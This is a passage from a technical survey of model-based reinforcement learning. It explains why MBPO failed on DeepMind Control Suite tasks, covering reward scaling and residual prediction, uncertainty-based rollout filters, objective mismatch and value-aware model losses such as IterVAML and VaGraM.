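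The agent can handle rejected transitions in two ways. In *hard-stop* mode, a rollout ends at its first rejection. If the agent keeps half of each batch, 100 rollouts become 50 after one step and 25 after two. In *non-stop* mode, all 100 continue to the maximum length, and the agent keeps the best 50 transitions at each step.

The supporting theory covers a rollout that follows the model until its first rejection and the real environment from then on. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces on any accepted transition, and let $w_t$ be the chance that the rollout is still using the model at step $t$. The value of a state–action pair can be wrong by at most

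$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon\,\sum_t \gamma^t w_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is $200\,R_{\max}$ if the rollout never leaves the model, and about $2\,R_{\max}$ if the rollout has a 50% chance of stopping at each step. Unlike the bound for MBPO, it contains no penalty for changing the policy. But an agent cannot switch to the environment in the middle of a simulation, so M2AC relies on the critic and on real transitions from the buffer. The bound does not account for the critic's errors.

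Pan and colleagues compared MBPO and M2AC on HalfCheetah, a running robot, after 25,000 real steps. MBPO's score dropped rapidly as they added noise to the dynamics, while M2AC was more robust. In a noisy version of the task, longer rollouts helped M2AC, but MBPO was sensitive to rollout length.

Keeping a fixed fraction of the transitions is easy because the scores only need to rank them in roughly the right order. But if the fraction is a half, the agent keeps half of every batch, no matter how good or bad the batch is.

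### MACURA and Infoprop: stopping where the model is unreliable

MACURA replaces the fixed fraction with a threshold $\kappa$, stopping a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds it. Rollouts can therefore run for many steps through familiar states but end almost at once in unexplored ones. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, arguing that MBPO's schedule assumes a model improves evenly everywhere, which is rarely true of a complex system.

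The agent has to measure disagreement for every simulated transition, so the calculation must be fast. MACURA compares the networks' Gaussians in pairs, using a measure called the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a computer can calculate directly from the means and variances. For a single predicted number, if two networks have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and their means differ by $d$, it works out as

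$$\frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

If the means differ by 1, the score is 0.125 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 12.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. A gap of 1 is unremarkable if outcomes normally vary that much, but a serious disagreement if they hardly vary. Scaling the gap this way stops the agent from mistaking a noisy environment for a lack of data.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the returns of a simulated and a real rollout from the same starting state, which holds as long as both stay in the region where the model is accurate. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step in that region, the returns over ten steps differ by at most about $1\,R_{\max}$, out of a possible $9.6\,R_{\max}$. The agent cannot observe when the real rollout would leave the region, so in practice it monitors only the simulated one. The bound also leaves out the critic's estimate at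 the end of the rollout, which is the source of the edge-of-reach problem.

MACURA learned from less data and scored higher than earlier Dyna-style agents on the standard simulated robots. Its results depend on how fast the trusted region grows. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat collecting useful new data as part of the problem.

A threshold on each step does not limit the total error, because fifty steps that each fall just below it can still add up to a very inaccurate state. Infoprop, which Bernd Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates uncertainty caused by randomness from uncertainty caused by lack of data and reduces the effect of the second kind on the simulated states. It also tracks the error that accumulates along each rollout and stops the rollout when that error is too high. On the usual simulated robots, this allowed much longer rollouts and gave better results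 than earlier Dyna-style agents.

### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

M2AC and MACURA both depend on disagreement between networks, so they can miss model inadequacy. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume each network can represent the environment accurately.

MACURA's score could even be misleadingly low when this assumption fails. Suppose the networks are too small for the task and their predictions are typically off by 1. Each network learns a standard deviation of about 1, and after enough training their means differ by only 0.1. The score is then $0.1^2/8$, or about 0.001, which looks like very close agreement. Abbas and colleagues used high variance as a warning sign, but here it lowers the score.

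Adding the learned variance to the score would catch this case, but the variance alone does not separate random outcomes from ones the network is unable to predict. In a noisy environment, the agent would therefore also avoid places where the model describes the randomness correctly. Acrobot is deterministic, so this trade-off did not arise in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues.

More hidden units do not always solve the problem either, because the form of the prediction also limits what a network can represent. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) give the example of a contact sensor whose readings jump suddenly, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. In the same work, M2AC and MACURA did no better than a random policy at making a simulated humanoid stand up until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed how the networks learned.

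## Why did one Dyna method succeed on one benchmark and fail on another?

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on the simulated robots of OpenAI Gym, and most researchers who built on MBPO did the same. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar robots and runs on the same physics engine, MuJoCo. By late 2024 about 1,000 papers had cited MBPO, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that had run it on the Control Suite, and in one MBPO failed to learn anything.

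### Two versions of a hopping robot

That result concerned Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared the Gym and Control Suite versions. Gym gives a bonus for staying upright and ends the episode when the robot falls. The Control Suite gives a reward between 0 and 1 on every step and runs the episode for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls. A robot on the floor gets 0, so an untrained agent gets very little reward. The Control Suite hopper also has one more joint.

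They ran MBPO, SAC and ALM (Aligned Latent Models) 30 times on each version. ALM, another Dyna-style agent, plans in a learned, compressed description of the state. On Gym, both model-based agents equalled or beat SAC. On the Control hopper, neither scored anything, while SAC learned somewhat.

The most obvious explanation was that episodes in the Control version don't end early, so Voelcker and colleagues removed early endings from the Gym version too. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. The missing early endings could therefore account for part of MBPO's failure, but not for ALM's. TD-MPC2, which also has a learned model but uses it to search ahead before each action, does well on the Control hopper.

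### The gap across 21 tasks

Nobody had checked whether Hopper was an exception, partly because MBPO is slow. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated that six runs on each of six tasks would take the original program 104 days on one GPU. They wrote a version that needed about four days, ran it with identical settings on six Gym tasks and 15 Control tasks, and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

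MBPO learned faster than SAC on Gym and finished with higher scores. On 15 Control Suite tasks, it matched SAC on some, learned more slowly on others, and never improved on its initial random policy on six. A follow-up paper reports seven failures on the same 15 tasks: two hopper tasks, three humanoid tasks and two with a four-legged robot.

MBPO without its simulated data is SAC, so Barkley and Fridovich-Keil blamed the simulated data. The comparison is less clean than it sounds, because they describe SAC as making one update per real step and MBPO as making 20, but they list 20 for both in their settings.

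ALM failed on the same six tasks, but a version whose actor learned only from real transitions did well on them. ALM differs from MBPO in most other respects. It builds on DDPG, whose deterministic policy explores by adding noise, and it uses simulated data to train only the actor. A quirk of SAC therefore can't explain why both methods failed.

### What the first paper ruled out

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tested possible causes one at a time, mostly on the tasks where MBPO had failed.

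They began with the model's accuracy. If $y$ is the correct output and $\hat y$ the prediction, their measure of error is

$$100 \times \frac{\lVert \hat y - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The model's error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. It settled above 25% on the failed Control tasks and above 100% on the hopper tasks, where 100% is the error of a model that predicts 0 for every number. These errors were measured on the replay buffer, the data the model trained on. The model could not reproduce transitions it had already seen, so compounding error cannot explain the errors.

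In experiments on hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, where the robot only has to stand up, scores fell as the simulated share of each batch rose from 0 to 95%. On humanoid-stand, even a small amount of simulated data severely hurt performance.

Tuning did not help either. The 441 runs covered 174 combinations of settings, varying the size of the networks, the learning rate, how often and how long the model trained, how many transitions it simulated, and how many networks the agent kept. Some combinations reduced the model's error, but none learned reliably. In the larger set of runs on hopper-stand, one run briefly reached a score of 93 and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps. No combination changed what the networks predicted or the scale of those predictions, and both later turned out to matter.

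In the most telling test, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced MBPO's learned model with the simulator itself, which they modified so that it could start from any stored state and produce one-step transitions. They kept MBPO's other settings and used six Control tasks, some on which MBPO had been promising and some on which it had failed. With this perfect model, MBPO began to learn on tasks where it had learned nothing, but on four of the six it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

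They also found that on some failed tasks, MBPO's critic produced estimates of around −100,000,000. Control rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount of 0.99, the discounted rewards from any state total between 0 and 100. (SAC's bonus for varied actions shifts these limits somewhat.) On other failed tasks the critic predicted almost no reward, and on the four-legged robot it overestimated. The extreme underestimates were much milder with the perfect model, so they came mainly from model errors. Low estimates tend to persist because the agent seldom tests them.

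*Layer normalisation* rescales the activations inside a network, which limits how extreme its outputs can become. Adding it to the critic removed the worst estimates, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.

The last possible cause tested was loss of *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning after long training. Frequent updates make this loss worse, and the usual remedy is to reset the networks from time to time. Resetting the model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the actor and critic took MBPO from learning nothing to beating ordinary SAC by a wide margin on both tasks with the four-legged robot. On humanoid-walk, MBPO learned something but stayed behind SAC, and on the remaining failed tasks it still learned nothing. However, SAC with resets beat MBPO with resets on most tasks.

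Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap is fundamental and that modern techniques cannot remove it. They limited this conclusion to a subclass of Dyna methods, because DreamerV3, which is also a Dyna-style method, does very well on the Control Suite.

### Rewards on the wrong scale

Within months, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found a way to remove most of the gap. They posted the follow-up in October 2025 and have revised it since.

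To study the model without the policy collapsing, they trained SAC on one task where MBPO works (Gym's Walker2d) and one where it fails (humanoid-stand), and kept the replay buffer from the best agent on each. They then gave MBPO's networks the stored transitions a little at a time, as if an agent were collecting them, so the networks had good data on both tasks.

On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards close to 0 even though the buffer contained many rewards well above 0. This happened because MBPO trains each network to predict the state and the reward as one list of numbers, and rescales the inputs to a common range but not the outputs.

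Suppose the state includes a velocity of 10 and the reward is 0.8. Under MBPO's loss with a variance of 1, a network that predicts 0 for both has a loss of 50 from the velocity and 0.32 from the reward. Halving the velocity error reduces the loss by 37.5, over a hundred times the reduction from predicting the reward exactly. The learned variance could in principle correct this imbalance, because reward errors add more to the loss when the network predicts a smaller variance for the reward, but it evidently did not on humanoid-stand.

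The agent then trains mostly on these false rewards. Suppose a good policy earns 0.8 per step in the real environment, which gives it a value of 80. In a batch of 256 transitions, about 243 are simulated and have a reward near 0, while 13 are real. A critic that cannot distinguish them learns from an average reward of about 0.04, which gives a value of about 4, so standing up looks hardly better than lying on the floor.

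This is a better explanation for the critics that predict almost no reward than for those with extreme estimates. An estimate of −100,000,000 would require an average reward of −1,000,000 per step, so bootstrapping must have magnified some other error, perhaps in the predicted states.

The remedy is to normalize the model's targets before each round of training. For each number the model has to predict, the agent subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that all of them vary by about the same amount. It converts the model's predictions back afterwards. With this change, the model learned the rewards on humanoid-stand almost perfectly, and the critic's estimates rose as the agent explored. MBPO did better than the random policy there for the first time, but still worse than SAC.

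### Predicting the change or the state

MBPO's networks predict the difference between the next state and the current one, which researchers call *residual prediction*. If a joint moves from 1.50 to 1.52, the network has to output 0.02. Most parts of a robot's state change little in one step, so the network doesn't have to relearn the whole state. This method has long been standard practice.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil noticed that the networks' learned variance was much higher on humanoid-stand than on Walker2d, a sign that the networks were fitting the data poorly. When the networks predicted the next state directly, the variance dropped and the agent's scores rose.

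The drop in variance is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it may be due to the units if the comparison used rescaled numbers. Suppose a joint's position has a standard deviation of 1 across the buffer, but its change per step has a standard deviation of 0.1. After rescaling, an error of 0.05 becomes 0.5 if the network predicts the change but stays 0.05 if it predicts the position. The two variances then differ by a factor of 100 although the predictions are equally accurate.

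Their explanation for the harm is also incomplete. They note that small errors in predicted changes can grow quickly in unstable systems, but their rollouts were only one step long, so the errors had no time to grow.

The agent's scores are better evidence. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried all four combinations on the seven failed tasks, with three runs each.

| Scale of the model's training targets | Predicts the change | Predicts the next state |
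|---|---|---|
| Original | No better than random | Close to random |
| Rescaled | Modest gains, low scores | Strong on five of seven tasks |

Either change alone achieved little, which probably helps to explain why the earlier search had missed both.

With both changes and otherwise identical settings, MBPO beat SAC on all three humanoid tasks and both four-legged robot tasks, over six runs each. It also matched the original MBPO on all six Gym tasks. Widening the model's networks from 200 to 400 units raised some scores further. The main text reports these gains on the four-legged robot tasks, but the appendix reports them only on the humanoid tasks.

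### Filters did not catch the error

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested M2AC and MACURA, which discard simulated transitions when the ensemble disagrees, with one-step rollouts on Control tasks where MBPO collapses. Both methods failed with the original model despite this safeguard, and both recovered once the model predicted rescaled next states.

All of MBPO's networks train with the same loss on the same badly scaled numbers, so they can all predict rewards near 0. M2AC's penalty makes this slightly worse by lowering rewards that are already too low.

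Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not tune either method exhaustively. For MACURA they used its designers' setting for Gym's Humanoid, although the designers' settings varied a hundredfold between tasks. One-step rollouts also remove MACURA's main advantage, its ability to lengthen rollouts where the model is accurate. Still, the test shows that filtering alone is not enough when the model has a systematic fault.

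### Why Hopper remains unsolved

The repaired MBPO still fails on hopper-stand and hopper-hop. Its reward predictions no longer collapse and its variance is lower, but its scores barely improve.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect the robot's contact sensor, which measures the force on its foot. The reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. Suppose it is 0 in the air and 5 on the ground, and the model cannot tell from the current state whether the foot will land on this step. If both are equally likely, a single Gaussian fitted to the readings has a mean of 2.5, and most samples from it will match neither a foot in the air nor a foot on the ground.

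To test this, they removed the sensor from the agents' observations. The repaired MBPO then matched SAC on hopper-stand but still fell behind on hopper-hop. So the sensor seems to account for the failure on hopper-stand, but for no more than part of the failure on hopper-hop.

In the earlier experiment, MBPO did worse than SAC on Hopper even with a perfect model, which predicts the contact reading exactly. Better sensor predictions are therefore unlikely to be enough. Some of the difficulty must come from how the agent uses the simulated data, or from how hard it is to find any reward in this task.

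### A limit of Dyna, a fault in MBPO, or a narrow benchmark?

Little evidence now supports the claim that Dyna itself was failing. Voelcker and colleagues obtained strong results on the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks with MAD-TD, which uses simulated data for 5% of each batch. Using that same share in MBPO would do serious harm on humanoid-stand, so the difference must lie in the model or in how the agent trains. MAD-TD's scores fell steadily as they shrank its model, but the simulated data still helped a little even with 64 hidden units.

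An agent closer to MBPO provides similar evidence. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) runs 20-step rollouts from real states to find states the current policy would reach, then runs five-step rollouts from those simulated states to train both the actor and the critic. The agent makes only one update per real step. The paper tests it with the same settings on five Gym tasks and 18 Control tasks, including both hopper tasks and humanoid-stand. It clearly outperformed DreamerV3 over the Control tasks as a whole, and on Gym it was as data-efficient as MACURA in about a sixteenth of the time.

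Kubo and colleagues' model also rescales its training targets but still predicts the change in state, so residual prediction does not harm every Dyna agent. Their method differs from MBPO in other ways that could matter here. Each network learns one fixed variance per output instead of a variance that depends on the input, and the method limits the critic's targets to a plausible range.

When they removed the five-step rollouts, which leaves something close to MBPO, the agent did much worse on all ten tasks they tried. This version made one update per step, while MBPO makes 20, and it improved when they allowed more updates. Their work therefore supports rescaling as good practice but doesn't replicate the repair by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, who remain the main source for the claim that the repair works.

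There is still evidence against MBPO's way of using a model. Even with a perfect model, which has no scaling problem, MBPO had no consistent advantage over SAC in four of six tasks. Sims and colleagues also saw offline agents fail with exact dynamics. MBPO's 20 updates per step may be part of the cause, since resetting the actor and critic helped on several tasks. It is odd, though, that MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks with a repaired learned model but did less well with an exact one. The tasks differed, which may explain some of this. Comparing the two models on the same tasks would show how much of the repair's success comes from accuracy.

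A fault in MBPO's design best explains the failures on the five tasks where the repair worked, but the fault is not trivial. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil object to separating the model's failures from Dyna's, because a Dyna agent depends on its model to produce useful experience. SAC needs no model of the reward, so it cannot fail in this way. An agent that trains on 95% simulated data inherits the weaknesses of its model, including mundane problems with the scale of numbers.

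The fault persisted for six years because researchers kept testing on Gym, where it did little harm. Liu, Xu and Pan had even published a reproducibility study of MBPO in 2020. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton propose that, at a minimum, an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other tasks with similar goals. The two Hopper tasks don't meet this requirement, since even the ranking of the algorithms changes between them.

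The problem also affects agents that don't use models. DIAYN, which learns varied skills without any reward, learned several ways to hop in the Gym version but learned to collapse into different poses in the Control version, where falling over doesn't end the episode. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point to CrossQ, a replay-based agent that others found brittle on the Control Suite until they normalised its weights.

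It is harder to say which difference between the suites caused MBPO to fail. The most visible differences are early endings and the form of the reward, but MBPO did fairly well on the walker in both suites, even though the Control version never ends early. The Control humanoid also has looser joints than Gym's, and the two suites simulate physics with different numerical methods and time steps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that no single difference accounts for the gap.

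The evidence for the repair is also narrow, because it comes from the same two suites that revealed the problem. Both use the same physics engine, and in all of these tasks the agent observes joint positions and velocities directly. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil want researchers to record which features of a task make an algorithm fail, as well as its average score. An average over the 15 Control tasks would show a large improvement from the repair but would not show that the agent still cannot hop.

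## Can the model be trained to avoid the errors that change values?

Rescaling MBPO's training targets made each number the model predicts count about equally in the loss. But a task rarely depends on all of them equally, so several researchers have tried a loss that weights each error by how much it harms the agent.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A designer trains a model to predict the next state accurately, then uses it to collect reward, hoping that success at the first task brings success at the second. *Objective mismatch* is the gap between predicting accurately and collecting reward.

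They tested this hope with PETS, an agent that trains probabilistic networks on real transitions and uses them to search ahead before each action. They gathered 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah. For each model, they measured the agent's average reward over ten trials when planning with it, and the model's *likelihood*, the probability it gave to next states that really occurred. Training had maximised this likelihood. They computed it separately on transitions from an expert, transitions from PETS itself, and transitions spread across the whole state space.

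On the expert data, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. The data that covered the whole state space showed no clear trend. When Lambert and colleagues trained Cart Pole models on evenly spread data, reward peaked at a very different point in training from where validation error was lowest. Stopping training at the lowest validation error may therefore produce a worse model for control.

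They also built a bad model on purpose. They started with a Cart Pole model that earned a reward of 176, out of a maximum of about 180. They then adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its weights, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions was enough to spoil the attempt. Ordinary training would not search for such a model, but its loss does not rule one out.

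*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy may exploit the few errors of an accurate model, or may never expose the many errors of an inaccurate one. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of proposed solutions to this problem, describes predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of the agent's actions.

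As a simple fix, Lambert and colleagues tried giving transitions near an expert's path more weight in training. This helped when the training set was small, but with larger sets the results varied more. Performance fell when the data came from too close to the path, because the model had not been trained on the states the agent reached after a mistake. The method also requires the expert's path, which an agent normally doesn't have.

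Weighting transitions by their reward would avoid that requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expected it to work badly because the model would be accurate near the goal and inaccurate along the route there. Weighting by a value function avoids this problem, because values spread back from the goal along the route.

### From a planning update to a loss

A Dyna agent uses its model to compute targets for planning updates, so the harm that a model does in one update is the error in the target. Suppose the model predicts the reward correctly. The average target is $r + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$ with the real transition probabilities and $r + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$ with the model's. The rewards cancel, and what remains is $\gamma$ times the difference between the two expected values of the next state. Dropping the constant, squaring the difference and averaging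 over the states and actions in the data gives a *value-aware loss*:

$$L_V(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\left(\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right)^2\right]$$

If this loss is zero, planning with the model makes the same average update to $V$ as planning with the real environment, even if the model's predictions look strange.

Maximising likelihood controls the same quantity only loosely. It limits the L1 distance between the two distributions, and the error in the expected value is at most that distance multiplied by the largest value, a bound that the simulation lemma also uses. Suppose the warehouse model misplaces 10% of the probability, which makes the L1 distance 0.2. Moving that probability between neighbouring squares worth 5 and 5.1 changes the expected value by 0.01, but moving it from a square worth 5 to one worth 0 changes the expected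 value by 0.5.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called likelihood training "an overkill" for this reason, since it ignores how the agent will use the model. Their own method, *value-aware model learning* (VAML), had to deal with a circular problem. The loss contains $V$, but the agent needs the model to find out what $V$ is. They therefore chose a class $\mathcal F$ of possible value functions and replaced the squared gap at each state and action with the worst case over the class:

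$$\sup_{V \in \mathcal F}\left(\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,V(s')\right)^2$$

This worst case is easy to calculate for linear value functions. If $V(s') = \mathbf w^\top \mathbf x(s')$ and the length of $\mathbf w$ is at most $B$, the largest possible gap is $B$ times the distance between the real and predicted average features. The model then only has to predict the average features correctly, which is what an expectation model learns to do.

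With a broader class, the worst case covers more value functions, so the loss discriminates less between errors. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that minimising the VAML objective is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance if the class contains the value functions whose slope stays below some limit. Such a class includes functions that depend on any feature, so the model has to predict every feature well. The loss still takes account of how far apart two states are, but it no longer reflects what matters in this task.

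### Using the current values

*Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) introduced IterVAML, which uses the agent's latest value estimate instead of the worst case. The method builds on value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. In each round, the agent fits the model with the current $V$ in the loss and then uses that model to compute the next $V$, so the model only has to be accurate for one value function at a time.

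Suppose two numbers describe the warehouse robot's next state, its position along the aisle and the brightness of a lamp. The value rises by 1 for each unit of position and doesn't depend on the lamp. Model A is wrong by 0.1 about the position, and model B is wrong by 1 about the lamp.

| | Error in position | Error in brightness | Squared error | Value-aware error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
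| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Squared error makes model A look a hundred times better. For a planning update, model B is better, because its targets are exactly right.

A perfect model minimises both losses, so a network that can represent the environment and has enough data gains little from the value-aware loss. Farahmand stressed the case where no model of the chosen kind matches the environment. A network of limited size then has to make some errors, and the loss determines which ones.

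In practice the agent sees only one real next state $s'$ for each transition, so it uses $V(s')$ in place of the real expected value. This adds the variance of $V(s')$ in the environment to the average loss. That variance is the same for every model, so it doesn't change which model is best.

### Why the early losses disappointed

Farahmand proved bounds on the error of IterVAML but did not test the method with neural networks. *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods: When Theory Does Not Meet Practice* (Lovatto, 2020) combined value-aware models with an actor and critic on continuous tasks. Likelihood training often performed better than value-aware training and took less computation.

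Two years later, *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) identified two causes. The first is that the critic's estimates are unreliable for states it hasn't trained on. Suppose the real next position is 2, where the critic's estimate is 5. The critic has never trained on position 40, which lies outside the warehouse, but its estimate there also happens to be 5. A model that predicts position 40 then has a loss of zero. Hallucinated values like this one corrupt the model's training as well as the agent's updates.

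The second cause is that the model may be unable to leave such a solution. After the next round of learning, the critic's estimate at position 40 might be 3. The loss would then be 4, and training would move the prediction in whichever direction the critic's estimates rise around position 40, which may be further away from position 2. Training on squared error avoids this problem because it always moves the prediction toward the real next state.

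Voelcker and colleagues checked both causes on Pendulum, a task where the agent swings a weight upright. They first trained SAC without a model and saved its critic every 200 real steps. They then trained models on states drawn evenly from the whole state space, swapping the next saved critic into the loss every 1,000 training steps. This separated the effect of the loss from that of planning.

A linear model trained with the value-aware loss was stable and reached the lowest value-aware error of the methods compared, which is consistent with the early theory. A network with one layer of 16 units fitted the first critic well but diverged soon after the critic changed. It was flexible enough to achieve a low loss by predicting states that the pendulum can never reach.

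Adding a squared-error term with a weight of 0.01 to the IterVAML loss stopped the divergence on Pendulum. On Cart Pole, the combined loss still did much worse than MBPO's ordinary likelihood training.

### Weighting errors by the slope of the value

Voelcker and colleagues designed VaGraM (value-gradient weighted model loss) so that it never consults the critic at a predicted state. Close to the real next state $s'$, a straight-line approximation gives the value of a prediction $\hat s$:

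$$V(\hat s) \approx V(s') + \nabla V(s')^\top (\hat s - s')$$

The gradient $\nabla V(s')$ measures how steeply the value changes with each feature of the state. The value-aware error is approximately $\big(\nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s - s')\big)^2$. The critic now only has to be reliable at $s'$, a real state on which it has been trained.

This version still has wrong solutions, because errors in different features can cancel. If the value has a slope of 1 in both of two features, errors of +5 and −5 give a loss of 0, although the prediction is far from the real state and the straight-line approximation probably no longer holds. Voelcker and colleagues therefore used an upper bound that squares each term before adding them up. Apart from a constant factor, it is

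$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}(s')\right)^2 (\hat s_i - s'_i)^2$$

The errors of +5 and −5 now give a loss of 50. The loss is ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each feature of each transition. In the warehouse example it is 0.01 for model A and 0 for model B, the same as the exact value-aware loss. If every slope is nonzero, only the real next state gives zero loss, so a large enough network learns the same thing as with squared error.

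Voelcker and colleagues first tested VaGraM with planning by using it as the model loss in MBPO on Gym's Hopper, changing nothing else in the agent. With MBPO's usual networks of four 200-unit layers, the new loss made no difference. They then shrank the networks to three layers of 64 units, and then to two. VaGraM kept almost all of its performance, but the likelihood-trained agent got steadily worse, and with two layers it couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly.

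Part of that gap arises because VaGraM predicts a single next state, while MBPO's networks predict a mean and a variance. Voelcker and colleagues trained small networks to predict a single state with plain squared error, and these did clearly better than the probabilistic ones, though they became unstable later in training. VaGraM still achieved consistently higher reward than either.

In a second test, Voelcker and colleagues added numbers to the observations that were unrelated to hopping and had their own jumpy dynamics. Both agents could handle five of these distractors. With more, the likelihood-trained agent got worse as its networks used their capacity on the distractors, and VaGraM did much better than it with 15. Neither agent could reliably keep the robot up with 20. They attribute this to the critic, which had too little data to learn which numbers mattered, so its slopes could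 not guide the model.

The evidence from standard tasks is weaker. Voelcker and colleagues found a bug in their code after publication and revised these results. In the corrected version, VaGraM matched MBPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but was unstable on Ant, where the critic's slopes varied enormously from one state to another. This instability occurred even though training already clipped the largest 5% of the gradients. Normalisation removed the instability but made both agents worse on the other two tasks.

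VaGraM weights individual features, whereas the earlier fix by Lambert and colleagues weighted whole transitions. A weight on a whole transition applies equally to the robot's position and the lamp, so it can't make the model prioritize one over the other. Voelcker and colleagues also tried weighting whole transitions, using the value of the state, and that agent failed even on Pendulum.

### Losses that favour too little randomness

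VaGraM assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic. When it isn't, a designer may want a stochastic model, which can represent several possible outcomes. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) call a loss *calibrated* if minimising it also minimises the loss it stands in for. They proved that commonly used value-aware losses are not calibrated when the agent evaluates them with samples from a stochastic model.

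Suppose the warehouse robot skids into the left bay, worth 4, with probability 0.7 and into the right bay, worth 8, with probability 0.3. The expected value is 5.2. Let $q$ be the model's probability for the right bay. The agent draws one outcome from the model, draws one real outcome from its data, and squares the difference between their values. On average, and ignoring a constant, this gives

$$\underbrace{16\,q(1-q)}_{\text{variance of the model's values}} + \underbrace{(4q - 1.2)^2}_{\text{value-aware error}} = 6.4\,q + 1.44$$

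The second term alone is smallest at $q = 0.3$, the correct answer, but the sum is smallest at $q = 0$. The loss is lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the left bay and predicts a value of 4, because such a model has no variance of its own. The environment's variance was harmless because no model could change it, but training can reduce the model's variance, and here doing so makes the predicted average wrong.

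Averaging several samples from the model before squaring shrinks the unwanted term. The best $q$ is then 0.1 with two samples and about 0.28 with ten. Voelcker and colleagues instead estimate the variance from two or more samples and subtract it. An agent can draw several samples because it can query its own model as often as it likes, whereas it usually sees only one real outcome from each state.

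The problem is worse when the same loss also trains the critic, as in MuZero. Even with a perfect model, the simulated outcome and the real one are separate draws. The robot may land in the left bay in the simulation and in the right bay in the data, and the loss pulls the left bay's value towards 8. Over many such pairs, the values of both bays drift to 5.2. The average is correct, but the values no longer show which bay is better. Subtracting the variance doesn't restore the separate values, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the critic with ordinary temporal-difference updates.

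They tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments at each setting, with a fixed policy and models too limited to fit the transitions exactly. In almost deterministic environments, the correction made no difference. As the randomness increased, the corrected loss reliably gave more accurate values than both the uncorrected version and likelihood training.

A designer can also avoid the fault by using a deterministic model, since it has no variance to reduce. Such a model can work even in a random environment, where the average of two bays' positions may be a pillar, because a value-aware model only has to predict some position whose *value* is 5.2. If the value changes continuously between the bays, some position between them has that value. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a suitable deterministic model exists under general continuity conditions, though it may be hard to learn.

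Most recent agents make this harder by adding a second loss, which trains the model to predict a learned description of the next state. A flexible deterministic model would minimize that loss by predicting the average description. That prediction agrees with the value-aware answer only if the value is linear in the description (up to a constant), the same condition that Wan and colleagues found for expectation models.

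The larger experiments used seven humanoid and dog tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agents combined Dyna with decision-time planning: they took half of the next states in each batch from the model and also used the model to refine each action before taking it. Correcting the loss clearly improved the MuZero-style agent on the humanoid tasks, but it mattered less on the dog tasks and when the loss trained only the model. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with an IterVAML-style loss was best.

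IterVAML was stable in these experiments and did at least as well as the MuZero-style loss. This revises the conclusions of 2020 and 2022. Unlike the earlier agents, these planned over a learned description of the state. The second loss, which predicts that description, was not needed for stability, but without it the agent made no progress on the humanoid tasks. Value-aware training seems to work best as an addition to ordinary prediction.

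### A controlled test of which errors matter

Comparisons between whole agents can't show that the *location* of a model's errors explains a difference in performance, because different losses also produce different amounts of error. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) separated location from amount in *Not All Errors Matter*. Their agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six matter (the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open). The other six never affect the reward.

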